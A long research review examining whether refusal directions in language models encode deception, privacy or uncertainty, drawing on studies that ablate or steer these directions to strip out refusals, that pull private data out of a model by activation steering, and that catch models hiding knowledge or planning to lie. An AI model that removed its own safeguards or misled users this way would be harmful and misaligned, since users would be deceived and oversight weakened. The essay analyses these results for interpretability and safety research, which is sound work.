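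The scoring could add to this selection effect. The January evaluation counted an explicit "I can't help with that", a deflection or a non-answer as a refusal, and it also counted hedging that required a follow-up as a failure. If the same rules selected the prompts for each round, later sets could contain more prompts that produced hedging and fewer that produced flat refusals. The uncertainty component might then grow because the procedure had selected prompts that produced uncertain replies.

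Smaller sets also make the direction noisier. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that if one group of prompts is fixed and the other is a random sample of size *N*, the variance of their difference in means is proportional to 1/*N*. A sample of 7 prompts therefore gives 16 times the variance of a sample of 112.

That noise can lower the explained variance even if the true direction stays the same. Suppose the true direction has a squared length of 100, of which the concepts explain 4. If sampling 112 prompts adds noise with a squared length of 10, the concepts explain 4/110, or 3.6%. With 7 prompts, the noise grows to 160 and the concepts explain 4/260, or 1.5%. Both figures ignore the small part of the noise that lies along the concepts. Cristofano doesn't report how many prompts remained in each round, so the drop to 0.4% could partly reflect a shortage of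 data rather than refusal structure disappearing.

### One late layer of one small model

Cristofano removed refusals from five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, but gives the round-by-round coefficients for only one layer of the smallest. Other layers could give very different results, since Wu, Zhao and Chen found that the effect of steering with a concept varied sharply with depth. Across five Qwen3 models, the share of concepts that passed their tests ranged from 25% to 88% when they fixed the layer and strength in advance, and from 71% to 100% when they chose those settings using separate concepts.

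The sequel provides some evidence that the starting mixture is not unique to one model. Cristofano measured how far the refusal directions of Qwen3-VL-2B and the larger Ministral-3-14B lay along each of the 20 concepts, and the two profiles had a correlation of 0.865. Deception, "safety flagging" (warning labels) and legal language stood out, rather than privacy or uncertainty.

This usefully replicates the mixture before removal, but it doesn't test whether uncertainty overtakes deception in Ministral as refusals disappear. Some of the 20 concepts are also close to refusal by definition. One contrasts replies that comply with replies that refuse, and another contrasts stock refusals with blunt demands. Two models trained to refuse in similar ways could agree on these even if they represented privacy or ignorance differently. The sequel also finds that the profile changes with depth in Qwen3-VL-4B,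 so a single layer is unlikely to represent the whole model.

### What the model replied

"I cannot allow this" and "I do not know this" are Cristofano's paraphrases of the coefficients. The January paper doesn't print replies from successive rounds or count how many cited a rule and how many cited a lack of knowledge. The refusal rate doesn't separate these two kinds of reply.

This is the easiest premise to check and the most important for the claimed change in behaviour. If the replies in round 3 still said that the request was against the rules, a larger uncertainty coefficient wouldn't make them admissions of ignorance. A change to "I don't know" would support Cristofano's account, though the selection of prompts could also explain the change.

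### Controls that would test the reading

The most informative control would vary the model and the prompts separately. A researcher could compute the refusal direction in each edited model using the full original set of harmful prompts. If uncertainty still overtook deception, the shift would reflect a change in the model. The researcher could also compute directions in the original model using only the prompts that remained after each round. If the same shift appeared, prompt selection alone could produce it. Repeating this with random subsets of the original prompts, of the same sizes, would show how much of the change comes from small samples.

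Better concept vectors would test whether the names are accurate. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs of sentences per concept that differ only in the final word, such as "a flower is small" and "a flower is large". For uncertainty, the pairs could ask the same question about real and invented novels. For deception, they could contrast the model's true and false statements about harmless subjects, to separate lying from harmful requests. Scaling all the vectors to length 1, keeping them fixed across rounds and reporting every coefficient would then make the comparison meaningful. Repeating the calculation on random samples of the prompts would give each coefficient a margin of error.

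The explained variance needs a comparison with ordinary concepts and with concepts whose positive and negative labels have been shuffled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people when its brain scans were analyzed with a standard method. Cristofano's procedure would also benefit from a comparison with a model edited along random directions. If the mixture shifted in the same way after those edits, the shift would have little to do with removing refusal.

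Finally, people who don't know which round a reply came from could sort the replies by the reason given for declining. Interventions could then test whether the two reasons depend on different directions. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* runs this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing safety refusal and abstention at every layer and ablating the direction for one to see whether the other remains.

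## Deception: is a refusal a simulated constraint?

Cristofano took a large deception coefficient (6.42) as a sign that a refusing model behaves as if a rule prevented it from answering. But a "deception" vector could reflect several things, some of which don't involve misleading anyone. Work on political censorship gives good evidence that models sometimes hide or misstate what they know. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary safety refusals, and part of what researchers find in a refusal direction may just be how refusals are worded.

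### Five things a deception vector might pick up

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, asked Claude 3 Sonnet to write an email asking someone to send the user money. The model replied, "I cannot write an email asking someone to send you money," and added that this would be unethical and potentially illegal. When the researchers amplified a feature for scam emails, the model wrote the email and asked for $1,000,000, so it had already been able to write one when it refused.

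Was the refusal deceptive? Suppose a reply is deceptive if the model represents the truth but the reply would lead a reasonable user to believe something else. The answer then depends on which of five things the model was doing:

| What the vector might pick up | Present in this refusal? | When it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting what the model represents as false | No sign of it | Whenever the user would take the assertion seriously |
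| Withholding | Yes, openly | When the reply passes for a full answer |
| Secrecy | No, the model announces that it is declining | When the model denies that it is keeping anything back |
| Playing a rule-bound part | Possibly | When the model cites a rule that doesn't exist |
| Saying "I can't" where "I won't" is true | Yes, if taken literally | When the user concludes that the model lacks the ability |

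Calling the email unethical is an exaggeration, since people often ask relatives for money. But it would be a lie only if the model represented the request as acceptable; otherwise, it's a mistaken judgement.

Every refusal withholds something, and here the user can see that the email is missing. Withholding is harder to notice when the model appears to cooperate. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human raters were told to count a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but left out the core information. A user could mistake such a reply for the model's best effort.

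Secrecy doesn't require deception either. A doctor who won't discuss another patient keeps a secret without misleading anyone.

Cristofano's phrase "simulating policy constraints" best fits the rule-bound part. But developers do train models to decline some requests, so a model that cites a policy may be describing a real constraint. Similarly, a bank clerk who says "I can't give you that money" is honest even though the clerk could physically hand it over.

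The clerk's sentence also shows that "I can't" can mean either a lack of ability or a lack of permission. Claude gave an ethical reason, so few users would conclude that it doesn't know how to write emails. But "I have no information about that" would be plainly deceptive if the model had the information.

The scam-email refusal therefore openly withholds help and uses "cannot" loosely, but it probably isn't deceptive. If a researcher built a vector from the wrong examples, it could respond to open withholding or to the loose "cannot" and still be labeled "deception".

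### Playing the assistant

If models refused mainly because they were playing a rule-bound assistant, the refusal direction should overlap with the model's representation of that character. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compares the two in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It represents the character with an "assistant axis", the difference in means between prompts that bring out the default assistant and prompts that disrupt it.

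The cosine between this axis and the refusal direction was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. Squared, these figures mean that the axis accounts for about 1.4% of the refusal direction in Llama and 0.4% in Qwen. The negative sign also fits the theory poorly, because moving towards refusal moves the model slightly away from its default character.

Changing the model's persona can still stop refusals. When Zhong and Li steered Llama towards a compliant persona, its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, more than half of the steered replies were incoherent or only partly harmful, so steering did not simply make the model helpful to wrongdoers. The cosine similarity between the compliant persona and refusal directions was only −0.18, so this is another case where steering along one direction affects refusal even though the two directions overlap little.

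Zhong and Li conclude that the model's persona controls whether it expresses refusal. Their main evidence is that refusals returned to 96.8% when they removed the persona direction during steering, but not when they removed a random direction. However, they got the 96.8% by removing the persona direction at the point where they had just added it, which largely cancels the steering. Removing it slightly later brought refusals back to 85.9%. The experiment shows that an artificial persona can switch refusal off, but not that a model normally refuses because it is playing a part.

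### Secrecy and the word Claude couldn't forget

The Claude 3 Sonnet study provides the best-known evidence that models have features for concealment. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. One feature was active on text about secrecy or discreetness, such as passages on covert operations and secret court orders. When the researchers fixed it at five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret.

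This shows that the model has a feature that can cause it to conceal things, but not that the feature is active during refusals. The researchers also warn that knowing about lies differs from telling them.

Their second case is closer to a false claim about ability. They asked the model to "forget" a word, which it can't do because the word is still in the text it is processing. By default, the model replied that it had forgotten the word. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the final reply, and amplifying it made the model reveal the word and explain that it can't forget. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

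The model therefore had access to the truth while saying something false. But the user had asked for something impossible, and the model may have been playing along, as people usually do when they agree to "forget I said that".

The same study also looked at a real safety refusal. The researchers asked the model how to make methamphetamine and ranked features by how much they contributed to the word "cannot" in its reply. The top feature was a general one for harm, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, as one would expect if the model refused because it recognised harm. This is evidence against secrecy as the main cause, although it covers only one prompt at one depth in the model, and a secrecy feature may still have made a smaller contribution.

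### Models that know more than they say

Political censorship offers a clearer test of deception because researchers can check both the facts and whether the model knows them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and paired the questions with more than 1,500 facts.

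The models sometimes refused, sometimes deflected and sometimes stated falsehoods. For example, one replied that the Chinese government had always protected Uyghur traditions, but occasionally answered the same question truthfully. The researchers had picked questions that the models answered with low accuracy, so the results don't show how often the models mislead people in general.

The experiments show that the models held back knowledge. The researchers trained the smaller model to be honest on unrelated subjects, then asked each question ten times. It supplied 73% of the facts, up from 26% before the training. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must already have had them. Training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, which suggests that some of the gain came from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty.

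The study also tested whether the models represent their false answers as false. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. The training data paired each statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, with an instruction to be accurate and with an instruction to be inaccurate, so the probes couldn't rely on the statement's wording. They still helped identify false answers about censored subjects. In the smaller model, they did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answers, but in the larger model they did worse.

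Some of the false answers therefore meet a strict standard for deception. But the researchers scored honesty only for replies that weren't refusals, so the probe result is mainly about false answers. It doesn't show whether a refusal such as "I can't discuss that" has the same internal signature.

### What happens when the political direction is removed

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined how models get from recognising a sensitive subject to censoring it. It covered nine open models from five developers. Frank computed a political direction from 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched prompts on other subjects, then ablated it in four models.

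Probes separated the two sets of prompts perfectly in every model, but they also separated prompts about food from prompts about technology perfectly, and even learned randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions, some direction will divide almost any two groups. Frank therefore trained probes on five political subjects and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was between 94% and 100% in eight models, compared with about 50% for shuffled labels. So the models represent political sensitivity as something more general than individual subjects.

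Frank concludes that training mostly adds a policy on how to use that information and doesn't erase it. A comparison between languages supports this. In English, GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive prompts with accurate detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions on Tiananmen and Hong Kong. If one of those refusals claimed ignorance, the claim would be false.

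The ablation results are less convincing. Frank reports that three of the four models gave accurate answers once the political direction was gone. Human coders classified 32 replies from before the ablation and 32 from after it:

| Type of reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 |
| Politically evasive | 6 | 4 |
| Made-up or generic | 5 | 4 |

The models gave only two more accurate answers than before. They had refused only between two and five of 48 prompts to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove. These figures are compatible with the models revealing hidden knowledge, but they are too small to establish it.

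The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, behaved very differently. After ablation, 39% of its 96 replies described the wrong event, for example by replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Another 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. Frank infers that this model's political direction also carries facts about the subject. If so, false statements after ablation don't prove that the model lacked the facts before, since ablation may have damaged the model's stored information.

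It is unclear whether any of this applies to safety refusals. Frank compared the political direction with a safety-refusal direction computed from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In four of five models, the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed close to zero through most of the network. In the fifth, GLM-4, it reached 0.93 with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 at a similar depth with a broader set. Frank also writes that ablating the safety direction removes political censorship in Qwen3-8B, but coders classified 58% of the replies after that ablation as refusals or evasions.

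Political and safety refusals seem to use largely separate directions in most of these models, so we can't assume that evidence of political refusals hiding facts also applies to refusals about weapons or fraud. The comparison also shows that small samples can mislead. In another model, Yi-1.5, the cosine between the two directions was 0.83 with only eight pairs of safety prompts but 0.06 with 120 pairs. Cristofano's concept vectors also came from small samples, with 10 to 15 prompts a side.

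Counting refusals can even give the wrong impression of which model is more honest. On 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused four and the newer Qwen3.5-4B refused none. But an automated judge scored the newer model's answers 5.00 for pro-government slant, the highest possible score, and the answers Qwen3-8B did give 4.83. The judge tends to flag more political evasion than human coders do, so the exact scores mean little. Still, users can at least tell that an open refusal leaves something out, which they may not notice in a slanted answer.

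### The case for manner of speech

Alternatively, much of the refusal direction may represent how a refusal sounds. Refusals tend to be formal, apologetic and hedged. A vector built from examples of evasive language could overlap with the refusal direction for that reason alone, even if the refusals were honest.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* provides the best support for this account. The November 2026 study asked three small models 784 factual questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the features that make up the direction for declining all concern style, and only the one that produces the opening "As" is known to affect the reply. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, yet amplifying it never made the model begin with an apology.

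Steering often changed a reply's opening without producing a refusal. On 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, a strong push towards refusal made 97% of the replies start with refusal wording, but only 30% ended as refusals, because most of the others went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. Gemma 2 2B was easier to influence, and a very strong push turned up to 87% of its wrong answers into refusals.

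Steering in the opposite direction, away from refusal, is more informative about deception. In the study, when Qwen was steered this way on 30 questions it had declined, 77% of its replies were wrong answers. The same steering left most of its previously correct answers correct, so it had not destroyed the model's knowledge in general. Qwen was probably being truthful when it said it didn't know, because a concealed answer should have come out at least some of the time.

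This result may not extend to safety refusals. All of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and the study didn't test whether their direction matches the one for safety refusals. The directions that best controlled the opening word also had low cosines with the usual difference in means, which contained information about subject and date as well as style. A typical safety-refusal direction could therefore contain much more than an opening phrase.

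Joad and colleagues provide evidence that refusal directions capture more than a manner of speech. They computed one direction from refused harmful prompts and another from refused harmless prompts, using answered harmless prompts as the baseline for both. If the directions captured only manner of speech, they should be similar, because both contrast refusing with answering. In one comparison, their cosine similarity was only about 0.10.

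A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers measured the cosine between a reference direction for refused harmful prompts and two other directions. It was 0.68 for the direction that contrasts refused and answered harmful prompts, and 0.39 for the one that contrasts refused and answered harmless prompts. If wording explained everything, the two cosines should have been about the same. The model may word its refusals of harmless prompts somewhat differently, which would account for part of the gap, but the subject of the request or the reason for declining probably matters too.

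Base models could help separate the explanations, because they have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as assistants or taught a policy on harmful requests. If a direction built from refusing and complying phrases sorts prompts in much the same way before and after assistant training, that training can't have created most of the effect. Grammar and style would then be likelier sources than a simulated rule. This wouldn't entirely rule out deception, because base models learn from human writing, and people often say "I can't" when they mean "I don't want to".

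### Comparing truthfulness and refusal directly

No published study appears to measure the cosine between a direction for the model's own lies and a safety-refusal direction. Cristofano's deception vector probably contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so it doesn't fill this gap. There also appears to be no test of whether a probe trained on true and false statements classifies safety refusals as false. The closest evidence comes from two interventions, which support opposite conclusions.

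*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features labelled as deception and roleplay. It mainly studied whether models claim to be conscious, but two of its controls are relevant here. The first was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of them truthfully when the researchers suppressed the features and 20% when they amplified them.

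The second control used requests that the model would normally refuse, with 20 trials for each kind. A classifier rated how objectionable the replies were, from 1 to 5.

The best available evidence against the idea that safety refusals depend on deception comes from suppressing and amplifying these deception features. If the model used them to refuse, suppressing them should have let objectionable content through, but the average rating was then 1.35 for political requests and no higher than 1.05 for violent, toxic, sexual and self-harm requests. Amplifying them raised the rating to 2.05 for toxic requests and 1.90 for political ones, perhaps because the model became more likely to play a character, but barely changed the ratings for the other three categories.

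However, the classifier rated content and didn't record how the model declined. If suppressing deception had changed "I can't" to "I won't", both replies would have scored 1, so the score would not have shown the change.

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in Llama 3 8B. They trained a small addition to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and used it to obtain a direction for false answers. Steering the model away from that direction raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 14.4% to 26.1%. It also raised the share of harmful prompts that received unsafe answers from 0.8% to 74.8% on one test set and from 0.3% to 66.5% on another.

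The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and found some that contributed to both false answers and refusals. Disabling 20 of these shared heads also made the model give more unsafe answers. This fits the view that refusing and saying false things have something in common inside the model.

They may share something other than deception. Many wrong answers on TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, so a direction learned from them may represent error or a tendency to give a particular style of answer, rather than concealment. The steering comparison also lacks a random direction of the same size, so it can't rule out that strong steering disrupts refusal whatever the direction represents. The mildest steering towards truth that improved accuracy raised it by only about one percentage point and left unsafe answers below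 3%.

A deeper problem with treating lost refusals as a sign that the refusals were dishonest is that an honest model can still decline, either by saying "I won't help with that" or by giving its real reason. Making a model more truthful should therefore change its explanation before it changes its decision, and neither experiment measured explanations.

A direct test could start with the paired statements that Casademunt and colleagues used, which separate truth from wording. The resulting truthfulness direction could then be used to score three kinds of reply: a true "I can't" from a model asked to make a call without telephone access, a false "I can't" about a task the model can do, and an "I won't" about that same task. If "I can't" conceals a choice, only the false claim of inability should score as untruthful. If all refusals scored alike, shared wording would be the more likely explanation.

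In the test, the cosine between the truthfulness and refusal directions would also have to exceed the cosines between ordinary, unrelated concepts. It would also help to use replies without stock phrases such as "I can't". *Refuse without Refusal* compared models trained on refusals that only give a reason with models trained on refusals that also state the refusal explicitly. If the overlap with deception disappeared in the reason-only models, it would have come from the stock phrases rather than the decision to refuse.

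## Privacy and the other grounds for refusing

In Son and colleagues' phone-number questions, the model can't know a fictional character's number, shouldn't give out a real neighbour's and should simply provide the one for the Library of Congress. The wording of the three requests is nearly the same, so comparing them helps to show what "privacy" might be inside a model:

- A topic: the model represents that the prompt is about phone numbers, addresses or passwords. That signal should be as strong for the library as for the neighbour.
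- A reason: the model represents that answering would expose somebody. That signal should separate the neighbour from the library, and changing it should change whether the model refuses.
- A separate kind of refusal: privacy refusals have a direction of their own. Ablating it should stop the model from refusing the neighbour's number but not from refusing to explain how to build a bomb.

More than one of these could be true, since a model might use the topic to work out the reason.

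The neighbour example is also flawed, because the model has probably never seen the neighbour's number. It may decline because it lacks the information, as with the fictional character. A cleaner test would include the number in the conversation, for example in an email that the user has pasted in, so that missing information could not explain a refusal.

### Privacy as a topic

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 25 harmless privacy questions about public figures and institutions and 25 about fictional characters. A model that reacted only to the topic should refuse both sets about equally often. GPT-4 fully refused 8% of the questions about public figures and institutions and 52% of those about fictional characters. It did point out that Garfield, a cartoon cat, has no immigration status, but nearly all its full refusals were a stock apology that gave no reason.

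The topic could still be the cause despite that gap, because the two sets seem to ask for different kinds of data. The fictional examples include a social security number and an Instagram password, while the public ones include the address of the White House. Llama 2 refused to say where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had his office, on the grounds that it could not give the location of "any specific individual". Röttger and colleagues thought such refusals came from focusing too much on what the user asked for and too little on whom it concerned. Newer models may be less prone to this. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which used prompts that combine images and text, found GPT-5 models less defensive about privacy than about most other categories.

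Refusal rates for questions about invented people also depend on how replies are scored. *XSTest* counts "James Bond doesn't have a social security number" as full compliance, and the training data for *WildGuard* (2024), a tool that detects refusals, include such replies. Son and colleagues would count a model that declines to give a fictional character's number as abstaining. *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy benchmark for models that read images, scores "As an AI model I cannot" and "I cannot provide personal information" the same, so its refusal rate can't show whether a model lacked the information or withheld it.

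*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple classifier to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, using the model's activation at the last token of the prompt. For privacy it scored 0.963, which is the probability that it ranks a random privacy prompt above a random prompt from another category. Guessing would score 0.5. The average over all ten categories was already 0.903 at the model's first layer, which does little more than look up the words, so much of what the classifier detects is probably vocabulary. The classifier was also given only harmful prompts, so its score doesn't show whether the model distinguishes harmful privacy requests from harmless ones.

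Cristofano's privacy coefficient of 2.95 may reflect the topic too, if its concept vector came from sentences that merely contain personal details.

### Privacy as a reason

To separate the topic from the harm, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026, *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*) built 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories of harm, including privacy violation. In one privacy pair, the user in one prompt wants to secretly copy a coworker's private files from a shared computer, while the user in the other wants to back up their own files from it. Both prompts are about files on a shared computer, so taking the difference in means cancels out much of the topic.

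The resulting privacy vector still contains whatever privacy violations have in common with other harms. Park and colleagues therefore computed a general harm vector from prompts in all 11 categories and removed the part of each category's vector that lies along it. They added each remainder to the activations on harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The remainders for hate and adult content had the largest effects, while the one for privacy made the three models call harmless requests harmful only slightly more often. The ranking of the categories was nearly the same in every model, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

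So when a model recognises a privacy violation as harmful, it seems to rely mostly on a general concept of harm, and much of the remainder is subject matter. The test can't show whether that remainder led the model to identify a privacy problem, because the question was only about harm in general. The category also consists of deliberate violations, such as data theft, surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them), whereas asking for a neighbour's number is milder and more ambiguous.

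In this experiment, a larger rise in the share of requests judged harmful also did not always come with more refusals. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate raised that share by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised it by just 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found even less that was specific to each harm. They trained a classifier for each of 55 subcategories, including data theft, and took a direction from each classifier. In nearly every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of all 55. This is weaker evidence than the matched pairs, because each classifier compared only ten harmful prompts with ten general-purpose harmless ones. All 55 classifiers may have learned what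 distinguishes ordinary instructions from the harmful collection, which would make their directions similar even if the model represents the harms differently. The common direction may also matter little for refusal, since ablating all 55 directions only changed the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 89% to 91%.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, come closest to running the cleaner version of the phone-number test. They built 250 scenarios in which an assistant handles messages for a user, under a standing instruction not to pass private information about other people to unauthorised recipients. Each scenario includes the private detail, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that it doesn't know it. Each also pairs a request to send that detail with a request to send a harmless work update.

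In all eight models tested, a direction computed from the two kinds of request separated them almost perfectly, with scores between 0.965 and 1.000 on the measure used above. Refusal rates varied much more. When the models had to reply in prose, gpt-oss-20b refused 34% of the requests to disclose private details and Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6%. When Llama had to act through a communication tool, it refused 0.4%, although its activations still separated the requests with a score of 0.977. A model can therefore represent that a message is private without refusing to send it.

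That counts against the idea that a privacy signal is itself a refusal. It is weaker evidence that the signal is a reason for refusing, because of how the experiment was designed. The harmless request explicitly stated that the update contained nothing private or confidential, and the direction may partly detect that statement. A model could also refuse because of the standing instruction, regardless of what it represents about privacy.

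The privacy direction also differed between prose and tool use. The cosine similarity between the two settings was 0.19 in both Llama models and 0.67 in the larger Gemma 4 model, while separate estimates within one setting had a similarity of 0.97 or above. A privacy direction computed from ordinary conversations may therefore apply only to such conversations.

*PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025) reports that classifiers can predict from a model's activations on the prompt whether it will refuse a request for personal information, with a score of 0.89 in one Llama model. The classifiers may be detecting a general refusal signal rather than one specific to privacy.

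### Eleven kinds of refusal, none of them privacy

If privacy refusals are a separate kind, their direction should differ from the directions of other refusals. Joad and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this type, but privacy isn't one of their 11 categories. Six are about safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a person with a body, two cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one covers harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

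They computed a direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B. A selection of the cosines shows how widely they vary:

| Categories compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unsupported requests and questions with no definite answer | 0.80 |
| General safety and hate speech | 0.70 |
| General safety and requests that treat the model as a person | 0.23 |
| General safety and incomplete questions | 0.13 |
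| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous and incomplete questions | −0.06 |

Directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average cosine of at least 0.97, so sampling noise explains little of this. The source of the prompts may explain more. Nearly all the directions were computed using harmless prompts from one collection, but only the general safety direction's refused prompts also came from that collection. The other directions therefore include any differences between collections. These differences could explain why one safety direction was closer to the direction for indefinite questions from its own collection (0.72) than to the general safety direction (0.66).

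A privacy direction might fall among the safety directions if the model refuses because answering could cause harm, or nearer the inability directions if it refuses because it lacks the requested information. The only evidence related to privacy is one sparse autoencoder feature, which GPT-4 labelled "Malware and doxxing requests" after seeing the crime prompts that activated it most. When shown prompts the model can't handle, GPT-4 gave the same feature a label about transcribing attached media. The label evidently depends on which examples GPT-4 sees, so it tells us little about where a privacy direction would fall.

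Although the directions differed, steering along them had similar effects. Steering strongly along any of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single control, with more refusals of harmful prompts coming at the expense of more needless refusals. But part of the similarity is a ceiling effect. At a moderate strength, the direction for professional advice and the one for treating the model as a person both made Gemma refuse at least 95% of harmful prompts, but the first made it refuse 82% of harmless prompts and the second only 38%.

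The directions differed most clearly in the explanations for refusing. When the model was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering it along the direction for unsupported requests produced the reply that it was just a text-based AI without a body, while steering it along the crime direction produced the reply that stealing was wrong. Over 25 harmful prompts, every refusal that the unsupported direction produced in Gemma cited a lack of ability. Llama 3 was less consistent, and its most common explanation under the same direction appeared in only 40% of refusals.

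If a model asked for someone's phone number replies "I don't have access to that information", it may have declined because the person is private, but readers can't tell from the reply alone.

Joad and colleagues also checked whether their directions reflected the topic of the prompts. They had a language model rewrite one category's prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the direction and steered Gemma with it. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and three rewrites that turned other prompts into safety prompts added only four to seven safety explanations. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but the results show only that topic and reason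 can be separated in some cases. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test for privacy, which would keep the request for a phone number and change only whose number it is.

### A shared route to refusal

Different grounds could still lead to refusal through the same components. For each of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, whereas two random lists would share about 61. The researchers describe a common core, plus a tail of features for particular styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers or short replies that the request makes no sense.

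The size of that core may be misleading. Only a small share of features is active at any one token, so a category may have fewer than 1,000 features that favour refused prompts. Features tied at zero would then fill the rest of each list, and the same ones could appear in every list.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* offers better evidence for a common route to refusal, because it intervened on the features. It compared seven categories of harm and separated the features that appeared in all of them from those specific to some. Suppressing the specific features reduced activity in the shared ones by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5% and 19% when random features were suppressed. The specific features therefore seem to respond to the type of harm and feed into a common refusal mechanism. The seven categories come from the same set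 of 11 that Park and colleagues used, but the published averages don't report privacy separately.

The type of harm can also shape the reason a model gives for refusing. In a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, amplifying an infectious-disease feature made the model refuse a harmless question about testing a new bacterium, on the grounds that it might create a dangerous pathogen. Refusals on two other prompts also matched the amplified features. The researchers hand-picked all three prompts to be near the border between refusing and answering, so the result may not hold more widely.

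Two informal studies suggest that the routes are less unified. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* sorted 1,271 harmful prompts into 74 clusters by topic and found cosines of around 0.3 between refusal directions for different clusters in Qwen3 models. Clusters averaged only about 17 prompts, so noise may have lowered that figure. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* found two nearly perpendicular directions in models with about 9 billion parameters, and steering along them had different effects. One direction seemed to reflect both a category of harm and vocabulary, and the other mostly vocabulary. The post doesn't name the two categories, so it is unclear whether either is privacy.

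There is much less evidence on privacy than on uncertainty. Researchers have computed directions for abstention, compared them with directions for safety refusal, and steered with or ablated both. No published study appears to have done the same for privacy refusals as a separate category. Son and colleagues use private phone numbers but group them with other safety refusals, so a direction computed from that group can't isolate the contribution of privacy.

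## Not knowing and not being allowed

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. A person who can't remember who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* can look it up, whereas nobody can look up the result of tomorrow's coin toss. For a language model, it helps to separate three states:

- Lacking the fact: the model can't produce the right answer. Researchers test this by asking questions whose answers they can check.
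- Recognising the lack: the model's activations contain a signal that separates questions it can answer from questions it can't. The word implies nothing about awareness.
- Saying so: the reply tells the user that the model doesn't know.

What a model knows, its internal signal of whether it knows, and what it answers may not match. A model may lack a fact and have no internal signal that it is missing, or it may have that signal and still make up an answer. It may also claim not to know something it knows.

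A safety refusal doesn't require deception, privacy concerns or uncertainty. But once a model has recognised a reason to decline, it may write a safety refusal through the same process as an abstention, where it declines because it doesn't know the answer.

### Errors that look like knowledge

A model may name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together in its training text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this an associated hallucination in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. If the model has no information about a person named Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace, her name contributes little to the answer, and the error is an unassociated hallucination.

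The researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements. To sort the wrong answers, they stopped the end of each prompt from drawing on the name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on the name. They classed 1,406 such errors as associated and the other 7,381 as unassociated.

Classifiers trained on the model's internal states separated unassociated errors from correct answers with scores of 0.91 to 0.93, where guessing would score 0.5. For associated errors, the scores were only 0.58 to 0.69. The internal signal therefore seems to reflect whether the model is retrieving an association with the name, true or false.

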